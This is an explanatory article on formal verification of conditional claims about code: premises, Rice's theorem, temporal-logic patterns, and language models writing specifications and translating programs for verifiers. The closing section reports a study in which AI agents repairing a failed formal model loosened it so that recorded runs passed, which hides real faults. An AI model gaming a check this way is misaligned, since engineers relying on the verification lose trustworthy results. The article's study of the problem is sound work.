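# Checking conditional claims about software: formal verification and the reliability of language models that read code

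## What a conditional claim about software says, and what it takes to check one

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a computer program or chip behaves. It is often used to check conditional claims, which are claims that the program does a certain thing whenever certain conditions hold. For example, a bank needs every transfer larger than the balance to fail, and a shipping company wants every urgent and valuable air shipment to trigger emergency routing. The "if" part of a conditional claim is its *premise*, and the "then" part is its *conclusion*.

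Most programmers check claims like these by reviewing the code and running tests. Specialists can use a *verifier*, a program that searches for either a proof that the claim holds on every input or an input that breaks it. Now that language models are good at reading code, anyone can also paste a file into one and ask whether the claim holds. The three methods may give the same answer, but they provide very different evidence for it.

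### Premise, conclusion and "for all inputs"

In *Imandra CodeLogician*, Lin, Abdallah and colleagues (2026) illustrate their verification software with a function that sets the discount on an order. An order has a whole-number amount and a customer type, either standard or premium. The function branches on the customer type, compares the amount with 100, and returns a percentage.

| Customer | Amount | Discount |
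|---|---|---|
| Premium | over 100 | 20% |
| Premium | 100 or less | 10% |
| Standard | over 100 | 10% |
| Standard | 100 or less | 0% |

One conditional claim about the function is that whenever the customer is premium and the amount is over 100, the discount is 20%. The word "whenever" means the claim covers every order the function could receive, including orders that no customer will ever place. The possible inputs include premium orders for 101, nine trillion and minus 50. The last gets a 10% discount, since minus 50 is not over 100. The function has no rule against negative orders, so anyone who considers them impossible has to write that down as an assumption about the inputs, called a *precondition*.

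An order contradicts the claim only if it meets the premise and the conclusion is false. A standard customer's order for 500 does not meet the premise, so its discount has no bearing on the claim. If no input could meet the premise, the claim would be true because nothing could contradict it, which logicians call vacuous truth. The exact wording also matters. "Premium customers get 20% on orders of 100 or more" sounds like the same rule and differs from it by one character in the code, but it is false because a premium order for exactly 100 gets 10%.

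A condition is *sufficient* for a conclusion if it guarantees the conclusion, and *necessary* if the conclusion never holds without it. Premium status is necessary for the 20% discount but not sufficient, because premium orders of 100 or less get only 10%. Premium status and an amount over 100 are together both necessary and sufficient. Being premium and spending 100 or less is sufficient for the 10% discount but not necessary, since standard customers get the same discount on larger orders. Showing that a condition is sufficient therefore doesn't show that it is necessary. Necessity is a separate claim, with premise and conclusion swapped, that has to be checked too.

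The shipping question works the same way. Lin and colleagues describe a transport program that switches on emergency routing when at least three of four conditions hold: the cargo is worth more than 100,000, the deadline is under 24 hours, the route costs less than 1,000, and the route takes less than 72 hours. They ask whether the first two conditions always trigger emergency routing on an approved air route. Those two are sufficient because every air route in the program takes less than 72 hours, so a third condition always holds. They are not both necessary, since valuable cargo on a cheap, fast route meets three conditions without a tight deadline.

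### Testing against proof

The claim that the discount function gives at least 20% off every order over 100 is false. A standard customer who spends 101 gets only 10% off, and this one *counterexample* disproves the claim, so there is no need to check other orders.

Showing that a conditional claim is true is harder, because passing tests don't rule out a failure on an untested input. Even if a thousand premium orders over 100 each get the 20% discount, the next one might not. A programmer could have added a line that sets the discount to zero when the amount is exactly 7,300,412, and every test would still pass unless one of them used that amount. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues make the general point in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that for any input a finite set of tests leaves out, there is a program that fails on that input but passes every test.

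Testing every input is rarely practical, even when the number of inputs is finite. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Edsger Dijkstra (1970) calculated how long it would take to test a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. With 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications, each taking some tens of microseconds, the full test would have taken more than 10,000 years. Computers are much faster now, but they also handle larger numbers. If the discount function stores its amount in 64 bits, a machine that runs a billion tests a second would need more than 580 years to test every amount for premium customers alone. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none.

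Random tests can easily miss a rare bug. If a bug affects a share ε of the inputs, and k tests pick their inputs independently at random, the chance that every test misses it is (1 − ε)<sup>k</sup>. In an example from Amrollahi and colleagues, a bug affects one input in ten thousand, and a thousand tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes roughly 30,000 tests, and no number of tests reduces it to zero.

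Programmers who test the inputs where they expect trouble do better than chance, but only at finding the kinds of trouble they expect. The binary search routine in Java's standard library found the midpoint of a range by adding its two endpoints and halving the sum, and on very large arrays the addition overflowed. Nobody tested it on an array that big, so the bug remained for nearly a decade. Tests that score AI-written code have the same weakness. When researchers expanded the test suite of HumanEval, a widely used set of programming tasks, about a third of the solutions that had passed the original tests failed the expanded ones.

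Hillel Wayne describes exceptions to Dijkstra's remark in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function has few enough inputs, testing all of them is a proof. Testing can also complete a proof when the inputs can be divided into classes. One first proves that if the function is right on one member of a class, it is right on all of them, and then tests one member of each class. The discount function's inputs fall into four classes, one for each row of the table, so four tests are enough. The software of Lin and colleagues generates tests of this kind, including a standard order for 0 and a standard order for 101. But one has to analyse the code to know that there are only four classes, with no special line for 7,300,412. Dijkstra had likewise concluded from his multiplier that nobody can convincingly demonstrate that a mechanism is correct while it remains a black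 box, and that the only hope is to take its inner structure into account.

Wayne still considers testing the more robust tool for most work. A little testing may find a real bug, while a little verification often produces a warning that could be a false alarm, and people tend to ignore such warnings. This seems sound as advice on where to spend effort, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know that something *always* happens, because tests cover only a sample of cases.

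### What a formal check needs

A proof about software needs a mathematical object to be about. Huth and Ryan's *Verification by model checking*, a textbook chapter that treats hardware and software together, accordingly divides formal verification into three parts: a way to describe the system, a language for the properties, and a method for establishing whether the description satisfies them. In the terms used here, these are a *formal model* (a mathematical description of the program), a *property* (the claim in a formal language) and a verifier. For the discount function, the formal model defines what an order is and how the discount depends on it. The property might read:

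> for every order *o*: if customer(*o*) = Premium and amount(*o*) > 100, then discount(*o*) = 20

The verifier could be ImandraX, the engine Lin and colleagues use. Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, also counts the program's environment, such as the inputs other code will pass to it and the behaviour of the libraries it calls. The discount function calls no other code, so its environment is just the set of orders that can occur.

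A verifier's run can end in a proof, a counterexample or no answer. A proof shows that the property holds for every input of the formal model. For the property above, the proof is short because the premise leaves only one branch of the function open, and that branch returns 20. A counterexample shows that the property fails, as the standard order for 101 does for the "at least 20%" claim. The verifier gives no answer if it runs out of time or its methods cannot decide the property. That is unlikely with a function this small and much more likely with loops and intricate arithmetic. Lahiri warns against treating a missing proof as a bug, since the verifier can fail to find a proof even when the program is correct.

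Even a proof shows only that the program conforms to the property as someone wrote it, as Wayne stresses. If the shop meant to give premium customers a 20% discount from 100 upwards, the discount function has a bug even though the proof above is valid.

The name *formal property verification* comes from chip design, where engineers attach assertions, statements that should always be true, to the description of a circuit. According to *Property Checking with SystemVerilog Assertions*, an introduction from the chip-design toolmaker YosysHQ, engineers once treated assertions as executable comments, and an industry committee began to standardise the underlying logic around 1998. "Assertion" and "property" came to mean the same thing. The term "formal property verification" was established by the time DasGupta (2006) published *A Roadmap for Formal Property Verification*. Many assertions are conditional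 claims. One from OpenTitan, an open-source chip project, requires that every time a request signal goes high, an acknowledgement signal is high exactly two clock cycles later. Conditional claims about software refer to inputs, variables and results instead of signals and clock cycles. But a circuit has a fixed number of bits, whereas a program in a general-purpose language may handle lists of any length and loop any number of times, which limits what can be checked even in principle.

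### Rice's theorem

No verifier can settle every claim about every program. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice (1953) proved a theorem about properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general method can decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

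The reason is Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any given program computes the discount table above. For any program F, we could write a new program that first runs F, ignores its result, and then computes the discount. If F stops, the new program computes the discount table; otherwise, it never returns anything. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether F stops, which by Turing's result no algorithm can do for every F.

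The theorem rules out a single method that covers all programs, always finishes and is never wrong. Dropping any one of these requirements makes a lot possible. Rice remarked that special methods will exist for particular functions, and the discount function, with no loops and one threshold, is one of the easiest cases. Brown University's 2025 course *Topics in Programming Languages* teaches three practical responses. An analysis can err in a predictable direction, so that "safe" is reliable but "unsafe" only means "possibly unsafe". A tool can make educated guesses from past runs of the program. Or programmers can use a restricted language in which endless loops are impossible.

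Proofs get around the limit differently. Amrollahi and colleagues explain that a proof checker mechanically checks a finished argument about one particular program, so it does not have to decide whether a program is correct. Finding the argument is hard, and for some correct programs no proof will be found within the chosen logic or the available time. A verifier that takes any program as input and never gives a wrong verdict must sometimes give no verdict.

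Rice's theorem also applies to language models, because a language model is itself a program, so no amount of training will produce one that judges every program correctly. But the theorem does not prevent a model from answering correctly about a discount function. How often language models err on ordinary code has to be measured, because the theorem does not predict it.

### Reading code and using tools

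One way to ask a language model about a program is *code reading*, in which the model receives only the source text and answers without running the code or calling a verifier. Lin and colleagues test this under the label "LLM-only". Lahiri does so with a language model as judge, which gives a verdict on every program but nothing that can be checked mechanically. The reply may well contain a good argument, and for the discount function it could go through the four cases as a proof would. But a confident "yes, always" looks the same whether or not the argument is sound, so a reader who wants to be sure has to work through the reasoning again.

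Like a tester, a language model that can run code can disprove a claim by executing a suspected counterexample, if the program returns the wrong result. It can't prove a true claim by running tests unless there are few enough inputs to try them all.

A language model that can call a verifier can also return a proof. In CodeLogician, the system of Lin and colleagues, the language model translates the program into a formal model, ImandraX does the mathematics, and the language model puts the result into words. Lahiri describes such an arrangement as either a verifier with a language model as its front end or an AI agent with a verifier among its tools. The machine-checked proof is about the formal model that the language model wrote, so if the translation turned "over 100" into "100 or more", the proof could be valid and the answer about the original program still wrong.

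## Writing the claim so that a tool can check it

A verifier checks a property, but people usually state what they want in English. Turning an English sentence into a property requires five decisions: which inputs the claim covers, what the premise is, what the conclusion is, when the conclusion must hold, and which preconditions the inputs satisfy. Most sentences specify only some of these, so whoever writes the property has to decide the rest. Here are the decisions for two claims about the discount function, with each claim read literally.

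| | "Orders of 100 or more always get a discount" | "Premium customers always get a larger discount than standard ones" |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | any order *o* | any two orders *p* and *s* |
| Premise | amount(*o*) ≥ 100 | *p* is premium and *s* is standard |
| Conclusion | discount(*o*) > 0 | discount(*p*) > discount(*s*) |
| Moment | when the function returns | when both calls have returned |
| Preconditions | none | none |

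Both properties are false, for different reasons.

### Thresholds

The first claim fails only for a standard order of exactly 100, which gets no discount. Replacing ≥ with > makes the claim true. If the shop promised a discount on orders of 100 or more, however, the code needs correcting instead.

The type of the number matters too. In the test cases that Lin and colleagues generate for this function, the condition for large orders is "amount ≥ 101". That is equivalent to "amount > 100" only because amounts are whole numbers. If the shop started to record cents, an order for 100.50 would satisfy "amount > 100" but not "amount ≥ 101".

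Everyday words often imply a threshold without stating it exactly. A tutorial by Imandra, the company that makes ImandraX, includes a function that squares negative numbers and returns all other numbers unchanged. The property to check, given in a comment above the function, is that the result is always positive. Since the function returns 0 for 0, the claim is provable only if "positive" means "zero or more". Claims that use "up to", "from" or "within 24 hours" also need to specify whether the limit itself is included.

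### Claims about two runs

The second claim fails because the sentence leaves out a premise. A premium order for 50 and a standard order for 200 both get 10%, so the premium discount is not larger. The speaker was probably thinking of two customers who spend the same amount. The claim is true if we add the premise amount(*p*) = amount(*s*), because the premium discount is then 20% and the standard discount 10% above the threshold, and they are 10% and 0% otherwise.

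The claim doesn't require the amounts to be equal. It holds whenever the premium order is at least as large as the standard one. With no condition on the amounts, premium customers still never get a *smaller* discount, because their minimum of 10% is the most a standard customer can get. These are three different true claims, and the English sentence doesn't determine which one the shop wants to make.

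A claim like this compares two runs of the function, so no single run can violate it. A 10% discount on a premium order for 50 can be wrong only in comparison with the discount on another order. Many claims about fairness and consistency have the same form, such as "two applicants who differ only in gender get the same credit limit" or "a larger order never gets a smaller discount". To check one with a tool that examines one run at a time, a programmer can write a short program that calls the function twice and compares the results.

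Some properties involve more than two calls. The bank UBS had described to regulators how its dark pool, a private trading venue, ranked orders. Imandra formalised that rule and checked whether it was transitive, meaning that if one order ranks above a second, and the second above a third, the first must rank above the third. ImandraX took 0.028 seconds to find three orders that violated this property. A sorting routine that relied on such a ranking would still run, but its output would be effectively random.

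Hidden premises can also concern a single input. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) compares properties written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ones an earlier team wrote by hand for aerospace software. For an airspeed monitor, the earlier team assumed that the aircraft weighs more than zero, although this is not in the requirements document. Claude's properties followed the document and left the assumption out. The assumption seems harmless for real aircraft, but if a faulty sensor can report a weight of zero, the assumption excludes the case that someone should check. Lin and colleagues note that people often discover missing preconditions only when the verifier returns a counterexample that nobody had considered possible.

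### One claim in three notations

The corrected first claim, that every order over 100 gets a discount, looks much the same in different tools. In Python it can be an assertion, using the fact that "if A then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B":

```python
def check(o):
    assert not (o.amount > 100) or discount(o) > 0
```

When the program runs, this line checks only the orders that reach it. Verifiers for C, such as the ESBMC tool that Wang, Farrell and colleagues used, search for inputs that violate assertions like this one.

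Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. There the claim becomes part of the function's contract, its stated preconditions and postconditions:

```dafny
datatype Customer = Standard | Premium

function Discount(amount: int, customer: Customer): int
  ensures amount > 100 ==> Discount(amount, customer) > 0
{
  if customer == Premium then (if amount > 100 then 20 else 10)
  else (if amount > 100 then 10 else 0)
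}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition, and `==>` means "implies". Adding `requires amount >= 0` would set a precondition, and Dafny would check that every call satisfies it.

In ImandraX, the claim is a *verification goal*, a true-or-false function that should return true for every input:

```ocaml
lemma large_orders_discounted o =
  o.amount > 100 ==> discount o > 0
```

The claim about two orders simply takes two arguments:

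```ocaml
lemma premium_beats_standard p s =
  p.customer = Premium && s.customer = Standard
    && p.amount = s.amount
  ==> discount p > discount s
```

Imandra's reference page *Commands* also describes an `instance` command, which looks for a value that satisfies a condition. Using it to search for an order of 100 or more with a discount of 0 is a quick way to find the flaw in the original sentence.

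### What "always triggers" can mean

The discount function returns a number and stops, so there is little doubt about when its conclusion must hold. But a dispatch system may run for months, and "an urgent, valuable air shipment always triggers emergency routing" doesn't specify when the routing must happen. *Temporal logic*, a formal language for such claims, treats a run as a sequence of states and adds a few operators to ordinary logic: □ means "in every state from now on", ○ means "in the next state", and ◇ means "now or in some later state". The formula *p* U *q* means that *q* eventually happens and *p* holds until then.

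Let *P* stand for "such a shipment is waiting", *S* for "emergency routing is on" and *Z* for "the aircraft departs".

| Reading | Formula | What would violate it |
|---|---|---|
| In the same step | □(*P* → *S*) | a state with *P* but not *S* |
| In the next step | □(*P* → ○*S*) | a state with *P*, followed by one without *S* |
| Eventually | □(*P* → ◇*S*) | *P*, after which *S* never comes |
| Before departure | □(*P* → (¬*Z* U *S*)) | *P*, after which *Z* comes before *S*, or *S* never comes |

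"Eventually" sets no deadline, so a system that switches to emergency routing a week after the cargo has arrived still satisfies the formula. A log of a finite run can't refute the formula, because the system might still switch later.

People who work with requirements disagree about when the conclusion of a conditional should hold. For *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021) gave 12 conditional sentences to 104 practitioners, nearly all of them in Germany. In 30% of the answers, practitioners placed the conclusion at the same time as the premise, in 20% immediately afterwards and in 37% at some later point. In the other 13%, they considered timing irrelevant. They mostly agreed about "while", but not about "if" or "when". For one sentence with "when", 34 people chose the same time, 43 immediately afterwards and 19 some later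 point.

The practitioners were also split on whether the premise was necessary. When asked what happens if it does not occur, they said in 51% of answers that the sentence leaves this open, and in 47% that the conclusion does not occur either. They were split 45% to 54% even on sentences about an automatic car door, which everyone could be expected to understand. Fischbach and colleagues therefore advise authors to state the negative case explicitly, for instance with an "else".

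The negative case is easy to get wrong in temporal logic. The survey's formula for a necessary premise is □(¬*P* → ¬◇*S*), which means that in every state where *P* is false, *S* is false then and in all later states. If a system starts with no urgent shipment waiting, this formula forbids emergency routing forever, even after an urgent shipment arrives. The formula ¬*S* W *P* is closer to the intention. It keeps emergency routing off until the first urgent shipment arrives, where W is a weaker "until" that also allows *P* never to happen.

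### Property patterns

Few people should have to build such formulas from scratch. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999) give the example of an elevator that may pass a floor at most twice between a call and the opening of its doors there. This requirement takes one sentence in English but several lines of nested operators as a formula. They proposed a catalogue of templates, each translated into several formal languages, so that a person can pick the template that matches the requirement and fill in the events.

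Four of the patterns cover most conditional claims. The formulas come from *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, the Specification Patterns catalogue's page for linear temporal logic, with the letters changed to match the shipping example.

| Pattern | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | *P* is true throughout | □*P* |
| Absence | *P* never happens | □¬*P* |
| Response | *S* follows every *P* | □(*P* → ◇*S*) |
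| Precedence | *S* does not happen before *P* | ¬*S* W *P* |

The same-step reading applies universality to the whole conditional, *P* → *S*. Response and precedence are easy to confuse, but response allows emergency routing to come on without an urgent shipment, while precedence allows the system to ignore an urgent shipment. Ruling out both behaviors requires both properties. Even together, they don't require a separate urgent shipment for each activation, because precedence restricts only what happens before the first *P*.

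Each pattern also has a *scope*, the part of the run in which it must hold. The scope can be the whole run, the part before an event, the part after it, the part between two events, or the part after one event until another that may never happen. "While the airport is open, every urgent shipment gets emergency routing" is a response property with a limited scope.

Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 properties from at least 35 sources to see whether the catalogue covered what people write. It covered 511 (92%). Response was the most common pattern, with 245 examples, and 80% of all the properties applied to the whole run. Variants of response included 41 properties that forbade some event between cause and effect and 8 that required the effect in the next step. More than half of the sample came from the researchers, their collaborators and their students, but the three most common patterns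 were the same in properties written by other people. About ten of the 555 were clearly wrong, either because the formula did not match its prose description or made no sense.

### Language models as authors of properties

If specialists make such mistakes, we can expect a language model to make some too. A postcondition can be too weak, which lets bugs through, or too strong, which raises false alarms. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) illustrates both with a function that returns the largest number in a list. A postcondition requiring only that the result be at least as large as every element is too weak, because it accepts 20 for the list 5, 2, 10, which doesn't contain 20. One that also requires the result to be zero or more is too strong, because it rejects the correct answer −2 for the list −5, −2, −10.

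They asked 24 language models to write complete preconditions and postconditions from English descriptions of 40 programs, with ten attempts per task. No model got every task right, though the proprietary ones often came close when they failed. The newest of these were from the generation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so current systems may well do better. The models did better on preconditions than on postconditions, but the preconditions were also simpler. Of the 19 preconditions, 10 needed no statement about "every" or "some" element, compared with 5 of the 40 postconditions.

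A weak postcondition can still be useful. *Intent Formalization* describes an experiment in which postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs collected from large Java projects. On the aerospace requirements, Wang, Farrell and colleagues judged 46 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 58 properties logically equivalent to the handwritten ones. Some of the remaining problems came from the documents, one of which described any difference between three redundant signals as an error, while the program used the majority value.

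Errors are harder to notice when the language model also sees the code, because the model may describe what the program does instead of what the program should do. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this with C programs from programming contests. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro received a problem statement and a program, and wrote a contract for the verifier Frama-C to check. They were not told whether the program was correct. For 903 faulty programs, a good contract should describe the requirement and make verification fail. Each model wrote such a contract for only about a quarter of them.

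That figure comes from models with their thinking modes switched off, and the researchers graded the contracts by running test cases, a method that agreed only moderately with human judgement. The grading could not classify a third of GPT-5.5's contracts, and some of those may have been right. But counting verification failures alone would have made the results look far better, since 694 of GPT-5.5's contracts failed verification and only 235 of those were graded as faithful to the requirement.

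The more dangerous contracts were those that a faulty program satisfied. Across the three language models, this happened in about 7% of the attempts on faulty programs, or 185 cases. In 111 of these the contract had followed the program's mistake, and in the other 74 it was too weak. Asking the models to work out the expected behaviour from the prose before writing the contract made almost no difference overall.

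One of the correct programs shows how a contract can pass without checking whether the code is right. The program had to count the cells in a diamond that grows by one layer at a time, and it returned 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied that formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it at once. Given the problem statement as well, GPT-5.5 defined the count layer by layer, as the statement did. That contract would have exposed a wrong formula, but Frama-C could not complete the proof. Across the correct programs, GPT-5.5's contracts passed 37% of the time when it had only the code and 25% when it also had the requirement.

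An easy safeguard is to try the property on a few cases with known answers, including some it should reject, before giving it to the verifier. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), a study of 110 Dafny programs, such examples exposed weak postconditions in programs that had passed verification. Adding examples meant to fail helped with preconditions that were too weak and postconditions that were too strong, and Claude Opus 4.5 then corrected all four programs with those faults. For the discount function, a standard order for exactly 100, and a premium order for 50 paired with a standard order for 200, would have exposed both faulty claims.

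## Giving the verifier a faithful formal model of the program

Once the property is right, the verifier needs a formal model of the program to check it against. Some verifiers build one from the source code. Others have their own language, so a person, a translation tool or a language model has to rewrite the program in it. Either way, the verdict applies to the program only as far as the formal model behaves like it.

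### Reading the source or translating it

CBMC, a verifier for C, turns the source code and its assertions into a logical formula and looks for an input that makes an assertion fail. Kani uses CBMC to do the same for Rust. The programmer doesn't have to write a formal model, the same code always gives the same formula, and the formula includes details that a person writing a model by hand might skip, such as integer widths.

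But each tool handles only one or a few languages, and sometimes only part of one. Lahiri points out that even C has no single verifier for the whole language. CBMC, Frama-C and a third tool, VCC, treat memory differently and expect properties in different notations. Support for Python is weaker. When Lahiri ran the Python verifier Nagini on 206 short programs, half of them faulty, it proved none of them, mainly because it rejected 83% for lacking type annotations. After a language model added the annotations, 98% of the programs reached the verifier, but it still proved only 2%. Lahiri attributes this to missing preconditions and library descriptions rather than to Nagini itself.

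A tool that reads source code can also mistranslate it. *K-ESBMC* (2026) looks for such faults in the translation of ladder diagrams, a notation for industrial controllers, by comparing the verifier's version of a diagram with a separate, executable definition of the notation. Compiler developers find bugs in a similar way, by comparing two compilers.

Translation works for any source language, and it lets the translator leave out details that don't affect the property. But someone has to trust the translation. *PastaLean* (2026) uses fixed rules to turn Python into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and translates the contract with the same rules. It argues against using a language model to translate because the model may turn incorrect Python into correct Lean, which would hide the bug. Fixed rules can contain errors too, but people can inspect them once instead of inspecting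 every translation.

The two routes can also be combined. Lahiri had a language model translate Python into C for CBMC and, separately, into Dafny. CBMC found counterexamples for 65 of 103 faulty programs, and the Dafny route refuted 47. But CBMC follows loops only up to a fixed number of iterations, so Lahiri treated a run without a counterexample as inconclusive, and only the Dafny route could prove a program correct.

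As a rough guide:

| Program | Kind of claim | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| C | no failed assertion, overflow or bad memory access | CBMC or ESBMC |
| C | a contract that must hold for every input | Frama-C |
| Rust | no failed assertion or overflow | Kani |
| Python and similar languages | business rules with many cases and thresholds | translate into IML, the language of ImandraX |
| Any language | an algorithm with loops, preconditions and postconditions | translate into Dafny |
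| Any language | a claim that needs a long mathematical argument | translate into Lean |
| Concurrent or distributed systems | the order of events | translate into TLA+ |

TLA+ describes a system as a set of variables and the steps that can change them. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents three of the tools that work on this description. TLC visits every reachable state of a finite formal model, such as one with three servers. Apalache searches up to a limited number of steps using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. TLAPS checks proofs, which can cover any number of servers. An agent can use TLC and Apalache to discard a bad idea quickly before it attempts a proof.

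### Loops and changing state

Lin and colleagues give the example of a netting engine, a program that replaces many payments between banks with one net amount for each bank. Its core, slightly shortened, is a loop that updates a dictionary:

```python
def net(trades):
    pos = {}
    for t in trades:
        pos[t.payer] = pos.get(t.payer, 0.0) - t.amount
        pos[t.receiver] = pos.get(t.receiver, 0.0) + t.amount
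    return pos
```

IML has no loops and no variables that change. A translation could look like this, where `add` returns a new table of positions with one entry adjusted:

```ocaml
let rec net pos trades =
  match trades with
  | [] -> pos
  | t :: rest ->
      let pos1 = add pos t.payer (0.0 -. t.amount) in
      let pos2 = add pos1 t.receiver t.amount in
      net pos2 rest
```

The loop has become a function that handles one trade and then calls itself on the rest. The dictionary has become an argument, so each version of it has its own name. This lets us reason about a list of any length. If the positions add up to zero before a trade, they add up to zero afterwards, because the trade subtracts an amount from one bank and adds the same amount to another. So they also add up to zero at the end.

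The same method works for programs that run indefinitely. For a set of stock exchange rules, Lin and colleagues put the time, the trading mode and the waiting order into one record. A function takes this record and a message, such as a clock tick, and returns the next record. A claim about the running system then becomes a claim about the records this function can return after any sequence of messages.

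The translator also has to choose types, which Python code often doesn't specify, and decide what to leave out. Specula, an AI agent that writes TLA+, had to check that a concurrent hash map never loses an entry. It modeled the map's slots and pointers in detail but left out the hash function, because the claim doesn't depend on how the function distributes the entries.

### Library calls

Suppose the transport program fetched its route times from an outside service instead of computing them. Because the service's code isn't available to the verifier, the usual solution is to model it as an *opaque function*, which has a name and types but no body. The verifier must then allow for any result, and the claim that valuable, urgent air cargo always triggers emergency routing fails. One counterexample is an air route that costs 1,000 and takes 80 hours. Only two of the four conditions are then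 true, and the program needs three.

An *axiom*, a statement that the verifier accepts without proof, can rule this out. In Dafny, the opaque function and the axiom look like this:

```dafny
datatype Mode = Truck | Rail | Air | Sea

function RouteTime(mode: Mode, distance: int): int

lemma {:axiom} AirIsFast(distance: int)
  ensures RouteTime(Air, distance) < 72
```

The verifier can prove the claim again, but only by assuming that the service never returns 72 hours or more for an air route. Nothing in the proof supports that assumption, so someone has to check it against the service's documentation or past responses. Contradictory axioms are worse, because they let the verifier prove any claim, true or false.

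Without axioms, an opaque function allows more behaviour than the real service has. A proof that something bad never happens still holds for the real service, because it covers every real result along with some impossible ones, but a counterexample may depend on an impossible result. A formal model that allows less behaviour than the program is more dangerous, because the missing behaviour may contain the bug. An opaque function can also allow too little, because a mathematical function always returns the same result for the same input. A clock or a random number generator can return different results, so its formal model needs an extra input that changes with each call.

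Opaque functions also prevent the formal model from running, because they give it nothing to compute. For functions such as sine, Lin and colleagues substitute an approximation with a known error bound, so they can run the formal model and generate tests from it.

If a library function is simple and well documented, the translator can write a definition instead. Lahiri's pipeline defines Python's `sum` in Dafny as zero for an empty list and otherwise the first element plus the sum of the rest, which a reader can compare with the documentation. The same pipeline got `max` wrong for a faulty program that computed the largest element of a list and added 1. The language model copied that program's loop, including the extra 1, into its definition of `max`. The property compared the program's result with `max`, so both sides had the same bug and Dafny proved them equal.

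Modeling the libraries a program calls is a large part of the work in practice. The developers of SLAM, a verifier for Windows device drivers, spent decades building and maintaining a description of the operating system. In Lahiri's experiment, the Dafny route proved 69 of the 94 correct programs that used only familiar built-in functions or none, but 3 of the 9 that imported modules or called less common built-ins.

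### Number types

The same claim can be true for one type of number and false for another:

| Claim | Unlimited integers | 32-bit integers that wrap around | Exact real numbers | Binary floating point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| if *x* < 24, then *x* ≤ 23 | true | true | false for 23.5 | false for 23.5 |
| *x* + 1 > *x* | true | false for 2,147,483,647 | true | false for 10<sup>16</sup> |
| (*a* + *b*) + *c* = *a* + (*b* + *c*) | true | true | true | false for 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |

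The formal model of the transport program measures deadlines in whole hours, so a proof about it doesn't cover a deadline of 23.5 hours. Lahiri found two proofs that were wrong for this reason. The Python functions accepted lists of any numbers, but the language model translated these as lists of integers, and the bugs appeared only with fractions.

Translating a program can hide an overflow or introduce one. Integers in Dafny and IML have no upper limit, so a plain translation of Java's old binary search would lose the original's overflow bug, and a verifier could prove the translation correct. To catch the bug, the translator has to define a 32-bit integer type. Dafny then requires proof that every result stays in range. Python's integers have no limit either, so translating Python into C can add an overflow the original lacked. Lahiri therefore requires the translated C to pass CBMC's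 built-in checks for overflow and invalid memory access.

The netting engine's net positions should add up to exactly zero, but binary floating point broke this rule because it cannot represent most decimal fractions exactly. If bank A pays 0.1 to B and 0.2 to C, Python computes A's position as −0.30000000000000004. Adding the 0.1 and 0.2 that B and C received leaves about −2.8 × 10<sup>−17</sup> instead of zero. Lin and colleagues found this violation and another caused by a negative amount. They replaced Python's `float` type with `Decimal`, which represents amounts such as 0.10 exactly, and then proved the zero-sum rule.

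The translation I have given for the netting loop would not have exposed the rounding fault, because IML's real numbers are exact.

The zero-sum rule holds in that formal model but not in the Python program. Lin and colleagues overlook a similar gap. They write that a proof about the London Stock Exchange's fees protects against floating-point errors, but the property they print is stated over real numbers, and real arithmetic never rounds. `Decimal` still rounds some results, such as 10 divided by 3, though its default of 28 significant digits is ample for payments.

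Floating point also includes NaN ("not a number"), a value for which even *x* ≤ *x* is false. Lahiri's pipeline used NaN in a counterexample to a supposedly correct program that finds the two closest numbers in a list. The counterexample works in Python, although whoever wrote the program's description probably never thought of NaN.

### Testing the formal model against the program

For a function that takes an input and returns a result, the simplest test is to run the program and the formal model on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Lin and colleagues count a translation as correct if the outputs always agree at the chosen level of detail. ImandraX's generated tests cover every case in the formal model, but not cases that the translation left out. Some inputs should therefore come from the source code, including the values on either side of every threshold.

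The order of steps matters in a system that keeps running, so comparing final results isn't enough. *Trace validation* compares the program's steps with those the formal model allows. An engineer or an AI agent adds logging statements to the program, runs it, and records each action along with the values of the important variables. TLC then checks whether the model can go through the same sequence.

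A spinlock, for example, lets one thread at a time use a resource while the others keep retrying. A log might record that thread 1 takes the lock, thread 2 tries and fails, thread 1 releases the lock, and thread 2 takes it. If the formal model has no step from "retrying" to "holding the lock", the log stops matching the model at the fourth entry, so the translator should look for the mistake there.

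An article published by SIGOPS, the operating-systems group of the Association for Computing Machinery, describes a finer version that cuts the log into single steps and tests each one separately. Each step consists of the state before, the action and the state after. This gives a pass rate for each action, and an early mismatch doesn't hide the results of later steps. Neither version can test code that never ran. In one test of a lock with separate read and write access, the log contained no example of one kind of read lock, so that action had no score.

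Trace validation also checks only that the formal model allows what the program did, so a model that allows *everything* would pass. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents exploit this when they repair a formal model that has failed. In a model of the storage system Kudu, an agent let a server overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived, although the real program overwrites entries only when they conflict. The recorded runs then passed, but in the model a delayed message could erase an entry that the servers had already agreed on.

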